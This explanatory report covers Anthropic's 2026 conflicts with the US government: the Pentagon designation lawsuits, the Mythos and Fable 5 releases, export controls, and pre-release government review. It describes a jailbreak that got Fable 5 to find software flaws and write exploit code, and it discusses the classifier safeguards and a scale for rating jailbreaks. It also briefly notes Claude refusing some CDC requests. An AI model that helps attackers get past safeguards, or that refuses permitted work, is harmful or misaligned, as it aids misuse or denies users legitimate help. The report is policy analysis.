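The other lawsuit went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military buys AI during a war.

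On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law it applied covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. The court therefore ruled against Anthropic without finding that it had attempted or planned sabotage.

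The courts disagreed about why the department had acted. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the penalties came when it refused the contract terms. Lin noted that the restrictions had also existed for years without trouble, and that the penalties came the day after Amodei criticised the department's position in public. Both descriptions are accurate, but the final refusal and the public criticism came together, so the timing can't show which one led to the penalties. Michael's memo supports Lin's interpretation, since he listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

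In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that the government could now designate any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics company would qualify if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

After the two rulings, the Defense Department could still remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies could use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels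 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, twelve days after Lin first ruled against the government, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the model a danger to the public because criminals could exploit the flaws it found, according to Albergotti (2026) in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

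The company therefore chose a restricted release, called Project Glasswing. It let selected companies and agencies use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in web browsers. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before any outsider received the model, and later gave government partners access too.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, compares Glasswing to the staged release of GPT-2 and notes that some people saw it as a publicity stunt. In both cases the company picked the partners. RUSI mainly objects that the industry has no shared standard for who qualifies for such schemes, and it asks what recourse those left out have. Officials who doubt the company's choice of partners will also find the restriction less reassuring.

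A dispute over one partner gave officials such a doubt shortly before the June release. In mid-June, Axios' *They screwed us* reported the White House's version, in which Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation directly linked to China's ruling party, and the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls when it found out. An unnamed source close to Anthropic told Axios that the case involved a global telecom company, that Anthropic revoked the company's access without any such threat, and that it had always worked closely with the government on widening access. Axios did not name the company or describe its alleged ties, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the mistake was, if it was one.

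Albergotti also reported, citing one unnamed person, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, whether it was the telecom company, or how it had gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials never raised Chinese access in the talks about the June export controls.

Anthropic announced a further expansion of access on 2 June, the day Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government examine their most capable models before any other partner did.

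### Officials who used the model anyway

While the Defense Department defended its designation in court, other parts of the government wanted Mythos. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed ways to work together on Mythos. Around the same time, according to press reports in the court record, the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use it, and the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier.

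Lin's injunction had suspended the government-wide ban by then, so civilian agencies were free to use Mythos. The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to explain, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and the second designation was still in force. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. On 4 March, a day after the department finalised the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

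Lin considered this behaviour inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority was less persuaded, partly because it saw the government's continued work with Anthropic as limited. Officials may also need a product from a company they distrust, and an agency with expert hackers can check a model's work itself. But if the NSA could manage the risk while using Mythos for some of the government's most sensitive work, a complete ban on Claude in defence contracts is hard to justify on technical grounds alone.

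### Competence, motives, loyalty and politics

Officials had doubts about Anthropic's competence, its motives, its loyalty and its politics. They often expressed these together, but each needs different evidence.

Distrust of competence is doubt that the company can do what it promises. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. If the White House's account of the telecom dispute is right, that case is more serious, because Anthropic failed to screen a partner for its most sensitive product. But Anthropic's head of public sector testified that government customers had only praised Claude's performance, and the government did not dispute this. Tests and better checks on partners could reduce this kind of distrust.

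Some officials distrusted Anthropic's motives. Hegseth accused the company of "duplicity" and said that it really wanted a veto over military operations. Michael accused it of using the negotiations for publicity. Yet Amodei gave the same reasons for refusing in months of private emails as in public. Anthropic also estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, which made its refusal a costly signal of the kind Spence described. The signal is a little weaker because a public stand on principle can also attract customers and investors. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion after the ban.

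The sabotage theory was based on distrust of Anthropic's loyalty, meaning doubt that the company would side with the United States when its own views pointed elsewhere. Michael's main example was an Anthropic executive who, in a conversation with another contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. In a brief quoted in MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026), Anthropic said that Hegseth had found no malicious code, hidden access or covert ties to a foreign adversary. If Anthropic did not know about the telecom company's alleged Chinese ties, they count against its competence rather than its loyalty.

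Political distrust had the most evidence behind it, since the two sides did disagree. Anthropic supported AI regulation and had lobbied against the administration's attempt to override state AI laws. Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth promised to replace Claude with a "more patriotic service". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences". However, a company's opinions about regulation are very weak evidence of whether its models are safe, and no safety test will change an official's mind about those opinions.

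Michael's memo linked these doubts by treating public criticism as a sign that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. Lin rejected that inference, and the D.C. Circuit majority avoided the question by holding that the law did not require bad intent.

### Anthropic's reasons for distrust

Anthropic also had reasons to distrust the government. It learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters described none.

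The government's later arguments gave Anthropic little reason to think that compromise would have protected it. Government lawyers said that the company might secretly alter Claude regardless of what its contract allowed. Lin concluded from this that accepting the department's terms on 27 February would not have been enough. At a hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

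The damage also went beyond government work, as more than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. An experience like this gives a company less reason to volunteer bad news.

The officials who imposed export controls in June were mostly different people, at the Commerce Department and the White House. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the Pentagon dispute had played no part in their decision and that the administration valued Anthropic's technical ability. After a G7 meeting that month, Trump said the company was no longer a national security threat, but his administration was still defending the designation in court in November.

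## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn three days after its release?

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 on the night of 12 June 2026 because the US government had forbidden the company to give foreign nationals access to the model, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. Officials acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak. They say the jailbreak exposed dangerous hacking abilities and Anthropic would not deal with it. Anthropic says the jailbreak was minor and officials gave the company little time and almost no evidence. Many details of that week come from reporters' anonymous sources, and both sides had reasons to shape the story.

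### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the version for the public, had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to any model. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

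Anthropic's teams, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

It is less clear whether the government approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified officials of the date several times and that they did not object. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had approved it. No law required approval, so officials could say nothing and avoid taking responsibility for the launch, and Anthropic could interpret their silence as consent.

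On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Reports differ on what led to the warning. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned the problem during a scheduled call with the White House about something else, and officials sent him to Bessent. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*). If so, officials were already looking for problems. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown, which makes its warning more credible. Axios reported that at least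 five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

On Friday morning Bessent met national cyber director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and others. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Dario Amodei then joined three calls with about half a dozen officials. He argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and the officials urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily.

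A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. A US official told Axios that Lutnick had phoned Amodei beforehand, at Trump's direction, to warn him of the letter (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Amodei called back that night when he realised he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick told him this was the goal.

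### Two accounts of the same Friday

| | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Hours of requests before the letter | A call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline |
| Request | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Take both models down |
| Evidence | Amazon's findings, which the NSA reviewed | A verbal description, and no details in the letter |
| Anthropic's response | It refused and dismissed the problem | It disputed the risk but did not refuse to resolve the issue |

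Most of the officials' account comes from unnamed people. One of them called the controls a "last resort after begging them for hours", in a Politico quotation repeated in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, wrote under his own name on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

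Anthropic complained about the missing evidence in its public statement, and a spokesperson confirmed to Politico that there was a deadline. Unnamed sources reported the 1 p.m. call and denied that Anthropic had refused to help.

The two accounts of the timing can mostly be reconciled. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and a quarter, about four hours before the letter. Officials could have spent hours asking, even though their first warning came with a 90-minute deadline. If the deadline ran from 1 p.m., they waited nearly three hours after it expired. The "24 hours" in some accounts must start with Amazon's warning on Thursday, because officials tried to reach Amodei only after their Friday morning meeting. However, an official told Axios that the talks with Anthropic began early on Friday,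 which conflicts with the account that officials first asked for Amodei around noon.

Anthropic also knew more than its complaint about evidence might suggest. Amazon had promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, according to Herrera and Nolan, and by Friday evening Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. It probably knew what Amazon had found, but not why the government considered it a national security threat.

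Whether Amodei refused to fix the problem depends partly on what he could have done in an afternoon. Anthropic later needed up to two and a half weeks to train and test a fix, so by the deadline it could only have paused Fable 5. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have avoided the export controls. Anthropic would still have lost the same customers for a while, but it might have avoided a legal order that also covered Mythos 5 and its own foreign staff.

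### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department restricts exports of technology with both civilian and military uses mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department normally publishes its rules, but it can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that certain exports now need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has often used these letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

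Lutnick's letter was far broader. Bloomberg (2026) reports that it required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving foreigners in any country access to it, and that it threatened criminal and civil penalties. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the letter would apply until the department sent another one.

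The letter also covered "deemed exports", which occur when a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. US rules treat this as sending the technology abroad, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office use Fable, just as it would for a customer in Toronto.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A billing address doesn't show citizenship, and many people used the model through other companies' software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to businesses, warned that a sales or coding tool might send foreign employees' requests to Fable without their knowledge. Because mistakes carried criminal penalties, Anthropic shut out everyone, including American citizens, whom the letter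 did not cover. If the US official's account of Lutnick's call is right, the department used its power over exports to recall a product within the United States.

The department's authority to do this is doubtful. Fable's users receive answers to their questions, but they never receive the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the most detailed legal analysis of the letter, cites three opinions from between 2009 and 2014 in which the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote use of software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is also considering a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it does not have that power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already claims.

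Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers that risk plausible, given what the models can reportedly do, but knows of no earlier case of the department using this power to restrict every foreigner in every country. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised a possible First Amendment problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

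Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives also questioned the procedure. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Members of Congress, 2026), they asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. They requested answers to their twelve questions by 26 June. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that "is informed" letters, unlike licence decisions, don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His explanation does not cover the public notice the members had asked about.

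The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. Anthropic obeyed the order but said that the government should block unsafe models only through a transparent process set out in law.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers found a way of prompting Fable to identify several software flaws, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. They disagree on what this implies about the safeguards.

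Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could write the same exploit code.

More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings.

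However, Anthropic's comparison shows only that these particular flaws were easy to find. The technique still got past the safeguards. To learn how dangerous it was, testers would have to try it on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities of that kind, but its published comparisons covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a similar threat because none had reached Mythos's level. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of double standards, because the same weakness in the safeguards matters more when the model can do more damage. But it justifies a ban only if the technique could give access to abilities that the other models lacked, and officials did not show publicly that it could.

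Anthropic's statements also left room for doubt. On 12 June the company described the discovery of a few minor, known flaws and did not mention the exploit code. Its later post about Fable's safeguards listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable should block. The code in Amazon's report was therefore of a type the safeguards were supposed to stop, although Anthropic called the work routine defence. This could make an official less willing to rely on the company's summary of the next jailbreak, even though it doesn't make this one dangerous.

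The two sides also lacked a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other three factors.

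The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been severe, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's jailbreak would probably score 0 too. A shared scale would help, but officials may want independent reviewers to apply this one, since it incorporates the argument Anthropic had just been making.

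Officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. No company knows how to build them. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed instead to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and to catch attackers through monitoring. It kept Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. It warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop all new frontier releases.

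Companies can make jailbreaks harder by blocking a larger number of harmless requests. Anthropic screens requests and answers with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous content. It sets them to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the limit still finds nothing dangerous. This safety margin was wider for Fable than for any earlier Claude model, and users complained about it.

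In response to Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable would resist a new one.

Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's own tester, tested both the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed, and the new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials could still reasonably have wanted stronger safeguards, since even the best in the industry may be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model, but then they needed to tell Anthropic what would be good enough.

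### The terms of Fable's return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, but later resumed. On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the controls. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

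Mythos 5 came back first, despite its weaker safeguards, while Fable remained offline. Officials knew who would use Mythos 5 but could not know this about Fable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of partners at any time, so the government had the final say over a choice that Anthropic had previously made.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it was still consulting the government about which other American and foreign partners could have Mythos 5 back.

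The 30 June letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives these terms from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw, and *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, lists the same three.

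Anthropic's announcement matches the letter but is more specific. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company promised government testers early access to the models and their safeguards, and help from Anthropic engineers. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to provide computing power for government research. The announcement did not mention Lutnick's warning that the department could bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

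Spencer Fane points out that the letter has no criteria for bringing back the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The threat of new controls constrains Anthropic, but its promises are so vague that it can't be sure it is keeping them, and outsiders can't check. For example, almost anything could count as a failure to look hard enough for security risks.

The arrangement also makes disclosure riskier. Anthropic has promised to report significant jailbreaks to a government that banned its product over a jailbreak Anthropic considered trivial. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's report that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. The promise counters this because Anthropic would now face worse consequences for hiding a jailbreak, but the company still has little reason to look for flaws that nobody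 else is likely to find.

### Security, China, retaliation or a misunderstanding

The most likely explanation is that officials had a real but unproven worry about the jailbreak and treated it as an emergency because they had already lost confidence in Anthropic's control of Mythos. Poor communication then made a compromise harder. Retaliation may have played a part, but there is little direct evidence that it was the main reason.

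The course of events supports the explanation that officials acted out of concern for security. They objected to a specific problem and lifted the controls after Anthropic dealt with it, whereas people with a grudge would have had less reason to respond to a better safeguard. Still, the new evidence was modest, consisting of a defence against one technique and a set of promises. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. A US official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Neither gave results or made clear whether the tests were finished before the letter went out.

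Fear that Mythos 5 would reach China is a better explanation than the Fable jailbreak for why officials cut off Mythos as well. Mythos users were selected partners who already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them very little. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and the company later told them that it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was the South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

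The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, Amazon's warning gave officials an opportunity to do what the NSA already wanted. The Post relied on anonymous sources, and Gizmodo noted that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the paper. Sources in WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* supported Anthropic's side of the telecom dispute, saying that officials had not threatened export controls when they asked it to cut off SK Telecom.

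In his letter, Lutnick named Chinese and Russian military intelligence as the danger, but this is weaker evidence of his motive than it seems, because one of the legal powers he used required him to cite a risk of that kind whatever his real reason was. None of the three commitments in the 30 June letter mentions China or the screening of partners. However, the approved list of 26 June let officials decide which organisations received Mythos, which is what they would have wanted if they distrusted Anthropic's choices.

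The case for retaliation starts from the Pentagon dispute and the fact that only Anthropic received such an order. Dean Ball, who had worked briefly in the Trump administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or an extreme form of caution about national security. But later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request, so officials did not reserve their caution for a company they disliked. OpenAI agreed to delay a launch, while Anthropic already had a product on the market and, according to officials, refused to withdraw it. That refusal could explain why the government treated Anthropic more harshly, even if it had no political motive.

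Some officials blamed Anthropic's manner. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company first responded to Amazon's report by saying "this is not a real issue". Anthropic considered "narrow" a precise technical description, but officials may have heard it as an excuse. Officials also complained that Amodei was at a wellness retreat when they tried to reach him, a claim a spokesperson called "absolutely false". Lutnick addressed the 30 June letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and Spencer Fane takes this as a sign that the two sides had bypassed Amodei in their negotiations.

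This explanation is convenient for the government because it blames a drastic order on Anthropic's manners. It is also hard to separate from politics, since officials resented Anthropic for consulting a security expert whom they considered a "radical Democrat". The expert's party has no bearing on whether a software flaw is serious. Axios' source suggested that if jailbreaks were unavoidable, the answer might be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". If a better attitude is what restored access, a safer model from a less agreeable company could stay offline longer.

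Government records could largely settle why the model was withdrawn. An NSA or CAISI evaluation from before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June would support the security explanation if it showed that the technique unlocked hacking abilities other public models lacked. Draft export controls from before the launch would show that officials were already worried about the spread of Mythos. Messages about the company's politics or its dispute with the Pentagon would point to retaliation, as Emil Michael's memo did in the contract case. Notes of the three calls would show whether Amodei refused to act or offered a fix that officials rejected.

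Outsiders could also test the security explanation against how officials treat another company. The House members asked Lutnick whether his department had judged all models by the same standard. The security explanation would look much weaker if researchers found a similar jailbreak in an equally capable public model from a company on better terms with the White House, and officials left that model available.

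## How much does US government review now decide about a release?

In the summer of 2026, US officials began to test the most capable American models before release and to influence who could use them first. No law gives officials a general veto over new models, nor does the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, and the White House denies that it approves releases. But OpenAI delayed the public launch of its GPT-5.6 model by 13 days at the government's request. The main dispute is whether a company could safely refuse such a request. This is hard to settle, partly because the government keeps its review rules secret.

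### The May agreements

The administration had spent its first year undoing President Biden's AI safety policies, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. On 5 May, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI evaluate their new models before release. CAISI would look for cybersecurity risks, possible misuse and other threats to national security.

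OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The May agreements brought in more of those companies. They gave officials an earlier look at more models but no power to stop a release, although the Examiner expected the reviews to influence how and when models came out.

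### What Executive Order 14409 says

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the administration argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory a testing programme should be. The resulting text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the programme entirely voluntary. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, until 1 August to produce a classified benchmark and a framework for using it.

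The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to see its own model's score.

The definition covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Biden's 2023 order, which used a computing threshold, could have covered such a model.

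Under the framework, a company can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose the trusted partners who will use it early. The order's stated aim in choosing partners jointly is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need covered models to defend themselves. Government involvement could therefore bring a model to some users the company would have overlooked.

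Under the order, the 30 days of early government access come before the date a company plans to release a covered model to "other trusted partners". Fortune (2026) wrote that companies could give the government early access for up to 30 days "before broader release", and many other accounts make the same mistake. If a company plans to give the model to its partners on 1 September, officials could have it from 2 August. The public might get it a week or a year after the partners, and the order does not mention that interval.

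The order lets officials examine a model before even a small group of outside companies can use it. But the 30-day period ends when those trusted partners receive the model, so a company waiting for general release cannot cite it as a deadline for the government. The order does not require the company to wait for a verdict, and it does not specify what happens if a company skips trusted partners and releases directly to the public.

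The best-known clause says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This prevents officials from using that section as the basis for a licence, but it does not limit their powers under other laws, which a later section expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls this a "stark contradiction" of the order. The controls were contrary to the order's spirit, but its wording did not rule them out.

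Companies have little protection if the process goes badly. The order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a company could not use it to sue officials who kept a model too long or rejected its partners without a reason. The government's formal position is also weak. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the problems.

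A lack of money may also limit the review, since the order relies on existing budgets. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that CAISI has $15 million a year and needs $84 million to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI plan. Underfunded testers would miss more flaws, so officials would be less reassured when a model passed.

### GPT-5.6, from request to release

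OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company knew it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 customers.

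The national cyber director's staff and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both at the White House, made the request jointly. Axios, citing an unnamed source, described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman told his staff about the limited release on Wednesday 24 June, according to two people who spoke to The Information. He also discussed the model that day with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to an unnamed source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

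The source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the most powerful of the model's three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of hacking skill while producing about a third as much output. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

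Capability may not be the whole explanation. On 22 June, the same week as the request, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that rivalled Mythos, and met much less political resistance than Anthropic had, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Officials may have worried less about a specialised security product than about a general model that OpenAI was about to offer to everyone. They may also have trusted OpenAI more than Anthropic, but then it is odd that they restricted GPT-5.6 days later.

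The preview began on Friday 26 June. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But according to Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said in an internal memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. Axios and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also described the partners as government-approved. If reporters quoted the memo correctly, the announcement understated how much control officials had.

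OpenAI agreed to the request but criticized it publicly. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, people defending computer systems and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the best route to a wide release within weeks. Altman began his post about the launch with "Bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day.

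The company had some reasons of its own for caution. It said it was phasing the release partly because tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It also used the preview to check whether its new safeguards were blocking legitimate work. But Altman had planned an open launch, so the company probably would not have limited the preview to a list of 20 customers without the government's request.

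CAISI tested the model further during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. That night, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would come out on Thursday, and it did. A White House official disputed that the administration had given a green light, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

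Both statements could be true in a narrow sense. The government had no formal permission to give. But OpenAI had restricted the model because officials asked, and it was waiting to hear whether they still had concerns, so an official saying they had none would have had the same effect as a permit.

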